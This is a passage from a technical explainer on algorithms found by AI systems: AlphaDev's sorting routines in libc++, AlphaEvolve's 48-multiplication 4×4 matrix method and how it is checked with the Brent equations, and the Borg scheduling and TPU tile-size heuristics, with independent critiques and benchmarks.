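The team also compared AlphaDev with stochastic search, an older method that makes random changes to a program and usually keeps the improvements. Starting from nothing, stochastic search failed to find the best fixed sorts. Starting from a good sorting network, it found programs as short as AlphaDev's for three, four and five items, and used less computing. For variable sorts, AlphaDev found faster programs even when stochastic search had a good starting point. AlphaDev examined at most 12 million programs, compared with up to 31 trillion for stochastic search.

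An engineer who already has a good fixed sort could therefore have found the shorter ones with the older method. AlphaDev's learning helped more when the search had to start from nothing or when the code contained branches.

### How the code entered libc++

Marco Gelmi, one of AlphaDev's developers, submitted the sorting code to LLVM in 2022, before the paper appeared. For sorting five items, the team translated a 43-instruction routine into C++ instead of the 42-instruction one, because the longer routine led to more efficient C++. LLVM's reviewers examined the submission in public, and it became the first change to these routines in more than a decade.

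The code was in libc++ in June 2023, when Tunney quoted it, but maintainers can rewrite a library's internal functions at any time without changing how programs use them. Readers can check whether a particular build contains AlphaDev's routines by searching its source for `__partially_sorted_swap`, the function that contains the swap move.

The best-known performance figures are up to 70% faster for five items and about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000. The supplement gives results for three processors and three types of number. For five items, the new code reduced the running time by 59% to 79%. For the largest lists tested, which had 262,144 items, the changes in running time were much smaller:

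| Type of number | Intel Skylake | ARMv8 | AMD Zen 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit integers | −0.97% | −1.69% | No significant change |
| 64-bit integers | −1.27% | −0.48% | −2.78% |
| Floating-point | +1.22% | −1.55% | −0.80% |

The 1.7% figure matches one of these nine results, for 32-bit integers on ARMv8. Floating-point sorting on Skylake became slightly slower at this size and at most other sizes from 16 items up. The gains shrink on long lists because most of the sorting time goes into splitting the list, which the new routines do not change.

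### Where the speedup on short lists came from

The 70% figure compares the new code with the old libc++ code, which was slower than the 18-instruction routine in the length table, so it does not measure how much the swap move helps. Tunney found that the old code swapped items with ordinary `if` statements, which compilers often turn into branches. The new code avoids branches, where the processor has to predict which path to take and loses time when the prediction is wrong.

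Mankowitz and colleagues credit both the lack of branches and the swap move for the speedup. Their results for four items suggest that the lack of branches accounted for most of it. AlphaDev saved no instructions for four items, and in Tunney's translation of the LLVM code, the four-item routine consists of five ordinary comparators with no shortcut. Its running time still fell by 57% to 75%, compared with 49% to 67% for three items, where the code uses the swap move.

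Branch-free sorting predates AlphaDev. In *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries*, Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues (2015) used code generated from sorting networks for the smallest parts of quicksort, a standard method for long lists. They found no real advantage in the number of comparisons and swaps, but the code ran significantly faster on modern processors because it avoided branches and let the processor carry out several instructions at once. AlphaDev's new contribution to these routines was the shortcuts, but most of the measured gain on short lists probably came from bringing branch-free sorting into libc++.

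Tunney also questioned whether the routines help in a complete sorting program. She added them to her own quicksort, which sorted 255 megabytes per second on her Intel computer. When she replaced them with a simple insertion sort for short lists, the speed rose to 275. Her program is much simpler than libc++, so this does not contradict the LLVM benchmarks, but it shows that a faster small routine can slow down the program that uses it.

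A later test, *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks* (2025), also had mixed results. On random lists, the routines for three to five items barely changed quicksort's speed. The routines for three to eight items made quicksort about 1.25 times as fast on lists of 10,000, but the gain shrank as the lists grew. The gains were larger, around 1.5 times, on lists already in order.

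### Is 17 the minimum, and is it the fastest?

*Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) disputed the claim that no routine for sorting three items has fewer than 17 instructions, and presented two shorter ones. The 14-instruction routine contains a loop, so it can run the same instructions more than once. The 15-instruction routine has no loop or branches, but it uses a small lookup table and kinds of instruction that AlphaDev did not use.

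Neri's examples disprove the claim as the paper worded it, but not the narrower claim that 17 instructions is the minimum for routines built only from comparisons, moves and conditional moves. Ullrich and Hack confirmed the narrower claim with their own exhaustive search. They count 11 instructions because they leave out the six that load and store the items.

The 15-instruction routine also shows a limit of testing only the order of the values. Its comparisons use the processor's carry flag, so they treat both values as unsigned numbers. Read as unsigned, −1 is a very large positive number, so the routine as printed would put it after 1, yet tests using only 1, 2 and 3 would pass. An engineer could catch this by confirming that the routine uses the right kind of comparison before relying on the 13 orderings, or by including negative numbers in the tests.

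Neri also wrote a simple routine in C++, which he did not claim was original, and recent compilers turned it into 18 instructions. In his benchmarks, AlphaDev's 17-instruction routine took 6% to 29% longer than his, depending on the processor and compiler.

Ullrich and Hack explain why removing an instruction may save so little time. The swap move removes a copy between registers, which many modern processors handle by relabeling the registers, without using the units that do calculations. The copy instruction still takes up space and has to be decoded, but it is among the instructions that slow a program least.

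Their exhaustive search also found all 5,602 of the shortest routines for sorting three items, so they could time every one. They compared these with other routines, running each alone and inside the larger sorting methods quicksort and mergesort. The table shows the fastest routine from each source in each test.

| Routine for three items | Alone (ms) | In quicksort (ms) | In mergesort (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
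| Fastest from the exhaustive search | 5.8 | 759 | 1,223 |
| Slowest from the exhaustive search | 10.9 | 982 | 1,595 |
| AlphaDev | 6.7 | 787 | 1,297 |
| Neri | 7.1 | 776 | 1,220 |
| Handwritten, using standard swaps | 6.6 | 778 | 1,318 |

The routines in the first two rows are the same length, yet one took almost twice as long as the other when run alone. AlphaDev's routine was faster than Neri's in that test but slower in both larger programs. The handwritten version was faster than AlphaDev's in two of the three tests. Some of these differences are small, and choosing the fastest of 5,602 timings favors routines that happened to run quickly when timed, so the top row may overstate the advantage of exhaustive search.

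Ullrich and Hack spent two weeks ruling out every routine for sorting four items that was shorter than 20 instructions, or 28 with loads and stores. AlphaDev and the human network had both reached that minimum. Ullrich and Hack presented the work in March 2025 in the distinguished papers session of CGO, a conference on compilers (Ullrich and Hack).

Their search was also much faster than AlphaDev's. On an ordinary computer, it found a routine for three items in 97 milliseconds, for four in 2.4 seconds and for five in 11 minutes. AlphaDev took about 6 minutes, 30 minutes and 17.5 hours, on far more hardware. Ullrich and Hack had to use AlphaDev's reported times because its code was not public, so the two methods were not measured side by side. Their method relies on rules designed for sorting without branches, whereas AlphaDev also handled branches and other tasks such as VarInt decoding.

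Choosing different instructions can improve speed more than finding the best routine within one set. Ullrich and Hack sorted three items in 4.57 milliseconds using the processor's minimum and maximum instructions, compared with 5.80 for the best routine with conditional moves. Vectorized sorting, which processes many values at once, gives a much larger gain on long lists of integers. Tunney measured Google's vectorized quicksort at 1,155 megabytes per second and her own program at 275 on the same computer. Mankowitz and colleagues noted that libc++'s standard sort did not support vectorized sorting at the time. An engineer who can use another library may gain far more by switching than by replacing the three-item routine.

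## Checking an algebraic identity: faster matrix multiplication

A matrix-multiplication algorithm is a set of formulas, so a computer can check it completely by expanding them and comparing the result, coefficient by coefficient, with the definition of the matrix product, which is the specification. Testing every ordering, which is enough for a sorting routine, does not work here.

AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications passes this check. Passing does not show whether the method was the first of its kind, or whether using it would make training faster.

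### Seven multiplications instead of eight

The school method multiplies two 2 × 2 matrices, A and B, by combining each row of A with each column of B. The top-right entry of the result, C, is

```
c12 = a11·b12 + a12·b22
```

Each of the four entries takes two multiplications and one addition, so the whole product takes eight multiplications and four additions. Volker Strassen found in 1969 that seven multiplications are enough. Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026), in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication*, write out his algorithm:

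```
p1 = (a11 + a22)·(b11 + b22)        c11 = p1 + p4 − p5 + p7
p2 = (a21 + a22)·b11                c12 = p3 + p5
p3 = a11·(b12 − b22)                c21 = p2 + p4
p4 = a22·(b21 − b11)                c22 = p1 − p2 + p3 + p6
p5 = (a11 + a12)·b22
p6 = (a21 − a11)·(b11 + b12)
p7 = (a12 − a22)·(b21 + b22)
```

Expanding the formula for c12 gives

```
p3 + p5 = a11·b12 − a11·b22 + a11·b22 + a12·b22
        = a11·b12 + a12·b22
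```

which is the right answer, because the two middle terms cancel. The formula for c11 expands to 12 terms, of which ten cancel and leave a11·b11 + a12·b21.

Strassen's algorithm saves one multiplication but needs 18 additions and subtractions instead of four. This isn't worthwhile when the entries are single numbers, but each entry can also be a block of a larger matrix. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 blocks takes about two billion operations, while adding them takes one million, so skipping one block multiplication saves far more operations than the extra additions require.

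The formulas stay valid for blocks, even though X·Y and Y·X usually differ for matrices, because they always keep the part from A on the left and the part from B on the right. Each of the seven block multiplications can then use the same formulas, so multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, where the school method needs 64.

### Why the check is finite

For 2 × 2 matrices with C = AB, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 ways to choose one entry from each of A, B and C. The definition of the matrix product assigns 1 to the eight choices in which the product of the entries from A and B is a term in the sum for the entry of C, and 0 to the rest. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) describes this cube of 64 numbers as the tensor that represents 2 × 2 multiplication.

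Each multiplication in an algorithm contributes its own cube. Strassen's p3 multiplies a11 by b12 − b22, and the result goes into c12 and c22. Its cube therefore has +1 for a11·b12 and −1 for a11·b22 in both of those outputs, and 0 everywhere else. Three lists of weights, one each for the entries of A, B and C, describe the cube completely. Mathematicians call a cube built from three lists in this way a rank-one tensor.

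The algorithm is correct exactly when its rank-one cubes add up to the target cube. If u, v and w are the three lists for each multiplication t, then for every choice of entries a, b and c:

```
sum over t of  u_t(a) · v_t(b) · w_t(c)  =  1 if a·b belongs in c

0 otherwise
```

These are the Brent equations. The number of rank-one terms equals the number of multiplications, and the smallest possible number of terms is the tensor's rank. Searching for a faster algorithm therefore means looking for a way to write the same tensor with fewer terms.

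Strassen's algorithm has to satisfy 64 equations. An algorithm for 4 × 4 matrices has to satisfy 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096. If it uses 48 multiplications, each equation has a sum of 48 terms. That makes fewer than 200,000 terms in total, which a laptop can easily handle.

The check also shows where a mistake is. Suppose someone copies Strassen's second output as p3 − p5. The coefficient of a11·b22 is then −2 instead of 0, and the coefficient of a12·b22 is −1 instead of 1, so two of the 64 equations fail. If every equation holds, the algorithm is correct for all matrices.

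Checking the identity requires only the three lists for each multiplication, however they were found. Novikov and colleagues published AlphaEvolve's lists in a notebook that anyone can run.

An engineer who wants to use the algorithm must also check the code that implements it, since a correct set of lists can still be turned into a faulty program. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) includes the step-by-step program for a later version of the 48-multiplication algorithm, along with a command that verifies the program in the algebra software Maple. This check is closer to deployed code than AlphaDev's proof, which did not cover the C++ translation.

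Satisfying the equations does not show that an algorithm uses the fewest possible multiplications. The best known algorithm for 3 × 3 matrices uses 23, and nobody knows whether 22 would be enough.

### What AlphaEvolve evolved

AlphaTensor, DeepMind's 2022 system, searched for the rank-one terms directly. It played a game in which each move subtracted one term from the target cube, and the aim was to reach zero in the fewest moves. For 4 × 4 matrices it found an algorithm with 47 multiplications, but the algorithm works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0.

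In modulo-2 arithmetic, the check only has to distinguish odd coefficients from even ones, so a coefficient of 2 passes where the specification requires 0, even though it would be an error with ordinary numbers. AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication algorithm is therefore valid in modulo-2 arithmetic but of no use for training a model.

AlphaEvolve instead rewrote a program that looks for rank-one terms. The first version was a standard numerical method, similar to training a neural network. For a chosen number of multiplications, it fills the lists with random numbers. It then measures how far the sum of the resulting terms is from the target cube and adjusts every number slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times.

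Novikov and colleagues print one example of how this program changed over 15 successive edits. The evolved version starts from smaller random values, adds noise to the adjustments so that the search is less likely to get stuck, and occasionally replaces some of the numbers at random. It also adds two penalties. One discourages large values, and the other pulls the numbers towards whole numbers and halves, growing stronger during the run.

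That last penalty matters because the evaluator rounded every number to the nearest integer or half-integer at the end of the search to get an exact algorithm. Before rounding, a numerical method might return 0.4998 where the exact answer is 0.5, and a list of such numbers satisfies the equations only approximately. Gemini was also prompted for programs whose results would already be close to integers or half-integers. A computer can verify the equations for these exact values with no rounding error.

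AlphaEvolve reduced the best known number of multiplications for 14 matrix sizes, by one to three each. The table shows four of these and two sizes where it matched the record.

| Matrices | Best known before | AlphaEvolve | Does AlphaEvolve's algorithm use complex numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 by 3 × 3 | 23 | 23 | No |
| 3 × 4 by 4 × 7 | 66 | 63 | Yes |
| 4 × 4 by 4 × 4 | 49 | 48 | Yes |
| 4 × 4 by 4 × 8 | 98 | 96 | Yes |
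| 4 × 5 by 5 × 6 | 93 | 90 | No |
| 5 × 5 by 5 × 5 | 93 | 93 | No |

AlphaEvolve found most of these results, including the 48-multiplication algorithm, starting from a simple program. For some matrix sizes, the researchers got better results by putting their own ideas into the starting code.

### What one multiplication fewer is worth

Using 48 multiplications instead of 49 saves about 2%. The saving grows when the algorithm works recursively, splitting a large matrix into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks, then splitting each block the same way. A matrix of width n = 4ᵏ allows k rounds of splitting and needs 48ᵏ multiplications, which equals n raised to the power log₄ 48.

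| Method | Exponent | Multiplications for width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| School method | 3 | 68.7 billion |
| Strassen | log₄ 49 ≈ 2.807 | 13.8 billion |
| 48 multiplications | log₄ 48 ≈ 2.792 | 12.2 billion |

At this width, the new algorithm uses about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's if both recurse down to single numbers. Neither algorithm's exponent is close to the theoretical record, which is below 2.3714. Moran and colleagues point out that many methods behind such records are useful only for astronomically large matrices.

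### Whether 48 was new

Methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, as Novikov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, but they cannot be used recursively. A well-known identity shows the problem. Let x1 and x2 come from a row of A, and y1 and y2 from a column of B:

```
x1·y1 + x2·y2 = (x1 + y2)·(x2 + y1) − x1·x2 − y1·y2
```

A program can compute x1·x2 once and reuse it for every column, and compute y1·y2 once and reuse it for every row, so the right side takes less work than it appears to. For 4 × 4 matrices, each of the 16 outputs takes two multiplications, the row products take eight in total and the column products take another eight, which makes 48.

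Expanding the right side, however, gives y2·x2 where the product has x2·y2. These are equal if the entries are numbers but usually not if they are blocks, so the identity fails at the first round of recursion. It also multiplies entries of A by each other, which no rank-one term can do. AlphaEvolve's algorithm has neither defect, and Novikov and colleagues compare it only with methods that also avoid both.

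In November 2024, six months before AlphaEvolve's result, Igor Kaporin published an algorithm for multiplying complex 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications. Novikov and colleagues call AlphaEvolve the first method to find such an algorithm, but Dumas and colleagues mention Kaporin's as a previous similar result. Moran and colleagues later proved that Kaporin's algorithm has no equivalent in real numbers, whereas AlphaEvolve's does, so the two algorithms are different, and AlphaEvolve's turned out to be more useful.

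### Removing the complex numbers

The version AlphaEvolve found uses complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. It also gives exact results for real matrices, but each complex multiplication takes four ordinary ones, or three with a standard shortcut. Its 48 complex multiplications can therefore take 144 ordinary ones. For a single 4 × 4 product of real numbers, that is more than twice the 64 multiplications in the school method. Neural networks are normally trained with real numbers, so the extra multiplications would have ruled the algorithm out for training.

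Dumas and colleagues removed it in June 2025, a month after the announcement. Their method rests on the fact that a matrix Y and its inverse cancel:

```
A·B = (A·Y⁻¹)·(Y·B)
```

Inserting such pairs changes the weights in an algorithm's lists without changing its result or its number of multiplications. The task was to find matrices that would turn all the complex weights into ordinary fractions at once.

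The algorithm's symmetries made it manageable to remove the complex numbers. The 48 terms fall into a group of 32 and a group of 16, and the symmetries generate each group from a single term. Dumas and colleagues therefore only had to make two terms and four symmetries free of complex numbers, which made the other terms free of them too. Their algorithm works in any number system where division by 2 is possible. The same approach removed the complex numbers from AlphaEvolve's 63-multiplication algorithm for multiplying a 3 × 4 matrix by a 4 × 7 matrix.

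Finding the right matrices took educated guesses. Moran and colleagues replaced the guessing with a procedure that either finds an equivalent version without complex numbers or proves that none exists. They recovered both results and also proved that no equivalent of AlphaEvolve's algorithms uses whole numbers alone. Fractions such as ¼ add little computation, so needing them matters less than needing complex numbers did.

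Other researchers use flip-graph searches, which start with a correct algorithm and repeatedly rewrite pairs of terms that share one of their three lists, without changing the total. If two terms come to share a second list, they can merge into one, which saves a multiplication. *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product* (2026) uses this property to describe which pairs are worth searching. Every intermediate algorithm is correct, so the search needs no rounding at the end.

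*Fast Matrix Multiplication via Ternary Meta Flip Graphs* (2025) reports such an algorithm for 4 × 4 by 4 × 8 matrices. It needs 96 multiplications, the same as AlphaEvolve's, but its only weights are −1, 0 and 1, so forming the sums requires only additions and subtractions. By early 2026, 276 of the 680 algorithms tracked in *Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats* (2026) used only these weights. Only 29 of the 680 needed fewer multiplications than Strassen's algorithm would for the same dimensions.

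### Why training might not get faster

Moran and colleagues note that fast algorithms are often slower than the school method in practice. The extra additions are part of the reason. The table gives the number of operations for one 4 × 4 product, where "other operations" means additions, subtractions, and multiplications or divisions by 2 or 4.

| Method | Multiplications | Other operations |
|---|---|---|
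| School method | 64 | 48 |
| Strassen, applied twice | 49 | 198 |
| 48 multiplications, without complex numbers (2025) | 48 | 315 |
| 48 multiplications, more accurate version (2026) | 48 | 284 |

The last row comes from *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026). Researchers now compete on this column as well as on the number of multiplications. For 3 × 3 matrices, *A 58-Addition, Rank-23 Scheme for General 3×3 Matrix Multiplication* (Perminov, 2025) kept the known 23 multiplications and reduced the additions to 58. The school method takes 27 multiplications and 18 additions, so it still needs far fewer operations overall when the matrix entries are single numbers.

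With large blocks, the additions matter much less, at least in theory. Suppose an engineer splits two matrices of width 4,096 once into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks, then multiplies the blocks with the school method. The 2026 algorithm would need about 25% fewer operations than the school method alone, but only about 2% fewer than two rounds of Strassen's. That 2% is unlikely to persuade engineers who have found no use for Strassen's algorithm in half a century.

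An operation count also leaves out the fact that some operations run faster than others on an accelerator. When a chip multiplies two matrices 4,096 wide, it uses each input number 4,096 times, but when it adds them, it uses each number once and may spend most of its time waiting for data. The 2026 algorithm includes 256 additions and subtractions of blocks, each of which reads two blocks and writes one. If all these reads and writes went through main memory, the chip would move as many numbers as 48 whole matrices contain. The school method has to read two matrices and write one, though in practice it reads some parts more than once.

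Programmers can avoid some of this traffic by combining steps while the data are still in fast memory. Dumas and colleagues list this as future work, which means finding an order of operations that needs little temporary storage and uses the cache well.

The hardware is also better suited to the school method. TPUs and recent GPUs contain units that multiply small blocks the way the school method does, by multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the results. A fast algorithm saves multiplications, which the chip already handles best, but its extra additions have to run on other parts of the chip, which do far less arithmetic per second.

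### Exact algebra and rounded numbers

The Brent equations assume exact arithmetic, but training uses numbers with few digits because they take less memory and the chip can process them faster. With these numbers, an algorithm that satisfies the equations can give a less accurate answer than the school method.

Strassen's formula for c12 shows how rounding can make the result less accurate. Suppose the computer keeps three significant digits, and let a11 = 1, a12 = 0, b12 = 1.23 and b22 = 1,000. The school method gives the right answer, 1.23. Strassen's method computes p3 by first subtracting b22 from b12, which gives −998.77, rounded to −999. Adding p5, which is 1,000, cancels the large numbers but gives 1 instead of 1.23, because the rounding error in p3 remains.

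The 48-multiplication algorithms form longer sums. The 2025 version adds or subtracts all 16 entries of A before computing the first product. The resulting loss of accuracy depends on the exact weights, so it can differ between two algorithms with the same number of multiplications.

Dumas and colleagues designed their 2026 version to reduce this error. Their upper bound on the error grows as a power of the matrix width, so a smaller power is better. The power depends on how one measures the size of the input matrices.

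| Algorithm | Input measured by all entries (root of the sum of squares) | Input measured by its largest entry |
|---|---|---|
| Strassen | 2.772 | 3.585 |
| 48 multiplications (2025) | 2.628 | 4.085 |
| 48 multiplications (2026) | 2.335 | 3.605 |

Both columns give bounds on the largest error in the output. The new version has the best bound by the first measure, but Strassen's algorithm has a slightly better one by the second. In tests on random matrices, the new version was almost always the most accurate of the fast algorithms compared, so the first measure seems to predict accuracy in practice better. The numbers in a training run are not random in this way, and a few unusually large values, like the 1,000 in the example, could cause larger errors than those seen in these tests.

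An engineer considering the algorithm for training would therefore check the coefficients once, then measure the algorithm's error on matrices saved from a real run, in the number format that the run uses. They would also have to time it against the best existing kernel on the chip used for training. The Gemini kernel speedup, which press reports sometimes confuse with this result, did not raise these difficulties because it changed only the tile sizes.

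## Choosing only among valid options: job scheduling and tile sizes

When a change can only choose among valid options, a poor choice wastes time or capacity, but the result is still correct. Reviewers can therefore skip the proofs that sorting routines and matrix algorithms need and focus on whether the choices are good.

AlphaEvolve's job-scheduling and tile-size heuristics both work this way. Existing code does everything except choose:

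```
options = everything that would work               existing code
choice  = the option that the new rule prefers     evolved code
carry out the choice                               existing code
```

### How Borg places a job

Google's scheduler, Borg, manages machines in groups called cells. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) gives a median cell size of about 10,000 machines. For each new job, Borg first finds feasible machines, meaning those that meet the job's requirements and have enough capacity. It then scores them and picks one. To save time, Borg checks machines in random order and stops once it has found enough feasible ones, so it scores only a sample of the cell's machines.

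The ranking matters because a bad one strands resources. Suppose one machine has 4 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory free, and another has 4 cores and 32 gigabytes. Either can run a job that needs 2 cores and 4 gigabytes. If Borg picks the second machine, that machine has 2 cores and 28 gigabytes left. A later job that needs 3 cores and 24 gigabytes then fits on neither machine, although together they have 6 cores and 36 gigabytes free. If Borg had put the first job on the first machine, both jobs would have fit.

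This is a bin-packing problem with two resources. The machines are the bins, and each job takes up some processor time and memory. The earlier example of packing documents into sequences involved only length. Borg also has to place each job as it arrives, without knowing which jobs will come next.

Borg's original rule spread jobs across all the machines, an approach called worst fit. This left room for sudden surges in demand, but few machines had enough space for a large job. Best fit fills each machine as tightly as possible, which keeps some machines free for large jobs but penalizes any job whose owner underestimated the resources it would need. By 2015, Borg used a hybrid designed to strand fewer resources, and Verma and colleagues found that it packed jobs 3% to 5% more efficiently than best fit.

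### The rule AlphaEvolve found

Novikov and colleagues started the search from the rule that Borg was using at the time. They publish the winning replacement in full:

```
c = processor time the job needs / processor time free on the machine
m = memory the job needs / memory free on the machine

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)
```

Along with meeting its other objectives, Borg prefers the machine with the highest score. The first two terms favor machines with plenty of room, because the job takes a smaller share of what is free. The last two terms compare the shares, c and m. Their sum is lowest, at 2, when c and m are equal, and it grows as they move apart.

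The table shows the scores for the job that needs 2 cores and 4 gigabytes, with a third machine added.

| Free cores and gigabytes | c | m | m/c + c/m | Score | Left after placing the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | −3 | 2 and 4 |
| 2.5 and 5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2 | −3.6 | 0.5 and 1 |
| 4 and 32 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 4.25 | −4.875 | 2 and 28 |

AlphaEvolve's rule picks the machine in the first row. Best fit would pick the second, where the job leaves the least space, and worst fit would pick the third, which has the most room. AlphaEvolve's rule also favors machines with more room, but it gives priority to those whose free resources are in roughly the same proportion as the job's needs, so that what remains is still useful to similar jobs.

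That preference is strong. A perfectly balanced match scores no lower than −4, which it gets when the job exactly fills the machine's free space. If one share is more than about 3.7 times the other, the last two terms of the formula alone add up to more than 4, so the machine scores below −4 and ranks below every perfectly balanced one, however much free space it has.

The lopsided machine is still useful for jobs that need mostly memory. Verma and colleagues found that 20% of lower-priority tasks requested less than a tenth of a core. A job that needs 0.1 cores and 2 gigabytes scores about −10.4 on the machine with 4 cores and 8 gigabytes free, and about −3.0 on the one with 4 cores and 32 gigabytes free, so the rule sends jobs like this to machines with plenty of free memory.

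The formula contains no tuned constants, and an engineer can work out any decision by hand. Novikov and colleagues considered deep reinforcement learning for the same task but chose AlphaEvolve because its rule performed better and was easier to understand, debug, predict and deploy.

Borg uses the rule to score only machines that have passed the feasibility check, so Novikov and colleagues call its decisions "effectively correct by construction". This assumes that the rule always returns a usable score. The formula divides by both c and m, so it fails for a job that requests no processor time or no memory, unless the surrounding code excludes such jobs, which a reviewer can quickly test.

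### From a simulator to the whole fleet

Google tested the rule in three stages. During the search, a simulator of Google's data centers evaluated candidate rules using past snapshots of workloads and capacity from across the fleet. Novikov and colleagues then tested the finished rule on recent workloads that the search had not seen. It did better than the rule already in production, so Google deployed it across the fleet and measured its effect there.

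The fleet measurements agreed with the simulator results. On average, the rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. That equals the capacity of 70 machines in a cell of 10,000.

A bad candidate does no harm in a simulator, and testing on recent data can reveal a rule that works only on the old snapshots. Deployment then tests whether the simulator matches the real system. A scheduler simulator can be quite realistic. Fauxmaster, described by Verma and colleagues, contains a complete copy of the code that controls a Borg cell and simulates only the machines. Novikov and colleagues do not name the simulator they used.

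An engineer also has to decide what the simulator should measure. Average utilization is a poor guide, because cells need spare capacity for surges and some jobs can run only on certain machines. Verma and colleagues instead removed machines from a simulated cell until its workload no longer fitted. A better packing rule fits the same workload on fewer machines, which costs less. They ran each test 11 times with different random choices and reported a machine count near the high end, since an operator wants to be fairly sure that the workload will fit.

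The 0.7% is a share of resources. The extra work done could be a little smaller, because fitting more jobs onto each machine makes them compete more for parts of the processor. Verma and colleagues estimated that each added task made the others need 0.3% more processor cycles per instruction.

### Why a large multiplication needs tiles

The tile-size rule applies within a single accelerator, where tiles have to fit into a small, fast memory near the multiplication unit. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs*, part of an online guide to running large models, says that this memory can supply data about 22 times as fast as the TPU's main memory. The fast memory holds 16 megabytes or more, according to JAX's *Writing TPU kernels with Pallas*, while a single 4,096-by-4,096 matrix in a 16-bit format takes up about 34 megabytes.

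Smaller tiles mean that the chip has to read the same numbers more often. Suppose both matrices have width N and the kernel cuts them into square tiles of width b. To produce one tile of the result, it needs a whole row of tiles from the first matrix and a whole column from the second:

```
tiles in the result           (N/b)²
numbers read for each one     2 · (N/b) · b² = 2Nb
numbers read in total         (N/b)² · 2Nb   = 2N³/b
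```

Doubling the tile width therefore halves the amount of data read, but each tile takes up four times as much of the small memory. The table gives the figures for N = 4,096. The last column includes one tile from each input and one from the result.

| Tile width | Numbers read from main memory | Numbers held in the small memory |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1.07 billion | 49,152 |
| 256 | 537 million | 196,608 |
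| 512 | 268 million | 786,432 |

The two input matrices contain only 34 million numbers between them, so a kernel with tiles 128 wide reads each number 32 times.

Whether this slows the kernel depends on the chip. According to How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*, the matrix unit of a TPU v5e, a chip designed for inference, is fully used only if it performs about 240 operations for every byte it loads from main memory. With square tiles of 16-bit numbers, a kernel performs b/2 operations per byte, where b is the tile width, so tiles 128 wide give 64. The tiles would need to be about 480 wide to reach 240.

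Each kernel needs three sizes: the height and width of the result tile, which can differ, and the length of the strip that the kernel processes in each step. JAX's *Matrix Multiplication*, a guide to writing such kernels, reports times for two choices of these sizes on a TPU v5e, using matrices 4,096 wide. The minimum times in this table are the amount of work divided by the chip's advertised speeds.

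| | All three sizes 128 | Height 512, width and strip 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers read and written | 1.09 billion | 218 million |
| Minimum time to move them | 2.7 ms | 0.5 ms |
| Minimum time for the arithmetic | 0.7 ms | 0.7 ms |
| Measured time | 11.8 ms | 0.9 ms |
| Share of the chip's peak speed | 5.9% | 78.5% |

The larger tiles made the kernel 13 times as fast, although they cut the traffic only by a factor of five. With small tiles, the measured time was more than four times what the traffic alone would take. Part of the difference probably comes from the fixed overhead of each step, since the small tiles need 32,768 steps and the large ones 128. The formula predicts which choice is better but not by how much, and a real kernel's choices are often closer than these two.

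The best tile size also depends on the shape of the matrices. On matrices 1,024 wide, the kernel with large tiles reached only 8.6% of peak speed. At that size it has just two steps, so it has little opportunity to load the next tiles while it works on the current ones. Even the kernel from Google's compiler reached just 9.1%.

### Searching for a tile-size rule

Engineers usually pick tile sizes by trying many combinations and keeping the fastest. They have to repeat this search whenever a model's matrices change shape, which interrupts researchers who are still changing the model. The alternative is a heuristic that takes any shape and immediately returns tile sizes. Writing a good one by hand is slow because the engineer has to know which shapes suit the matrix unit, how much of the small memory neighboring operations need, which extra operations the kernel includes, and how the compiler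 behaves.

Novikov and colleagues had AlphaEvolve write this heuristic for the Gemini kernel. For each candidate, the evaluator timed the kernel on real TPUs, using half of the matrix shapes collected from the kernel's users. Scoring candidates with a simple traffic formula would have taken less compute, but the JAX timings show that such a formula can be far from the measured time.

The other half was held out for testing. The new heuristic made the kernel 23% faster on average than Google's expert-written heuristic did, which accounts for the 1% cut in Gemini's training time. Automated experiments took days to do work that would previously have taken engineers months.

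The 23% improvement is an average, so a few shapes may have become slower, and a model that relied mainly on those shapes would lose time. Novikov and colleagues do not break the 23% down by shape. An engineer with access to the timings can check the worst cases and keep the old rule for any shapes on which it was faster.

A valid tile size can change only the last digits of the result, through rounding, because the kernel adds the same products in a different order.

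### Later rules for caches, databases and compilers

Many other parts of a computer system also separate finding valid options from choosing among them. Google has since used AlphaEvolve on several of these.

A processor's cache keeps copies of data that a program is likely to need again soon. When the cache is full, a replacement policy determines which block to remove. If it removes a block the program still needs, the processor has to fetch that block again, which takes time but does not affect the result.

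In *ArchAgent*, Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to write cache replacement policies in ChampSim, a widely used processor simulator. The main score was the number of instructions the simulated processor completed per clock cycle. On recordings of 11 Google workloads, a two-day search produced a policy 8.2% faster than LRU, the standard rule of removing the least recently used block, compared with 2.9% for the best earlier policy. The earlier policy updated its predictions only when a block left the cache. The new one updates them every time a program uses a block, so it learns sooner.

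A second search took 18 days and used SPEC 2006, a set of test programs that researchers have tuned cache policies on for years. It found a policy that was 8.0% faster than LRU, compared with 7.0% for the previous best. The final tests for both searches used longer runs of the same programs that had guided the search, so they are weaker evidence about new programs than tests on a held-out set would be. The tests were also simulations, and most processor simulators don't calculate chip area or clock speed, so Gupta and colleagues had to check by hand that hardware could implement the winning policies.

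*ArchAgent v2* (2026) is a follow-up on data prefetching, in which the processor loads data before a program needs it. A wrong prediction there also wastes only time and memory traffic.

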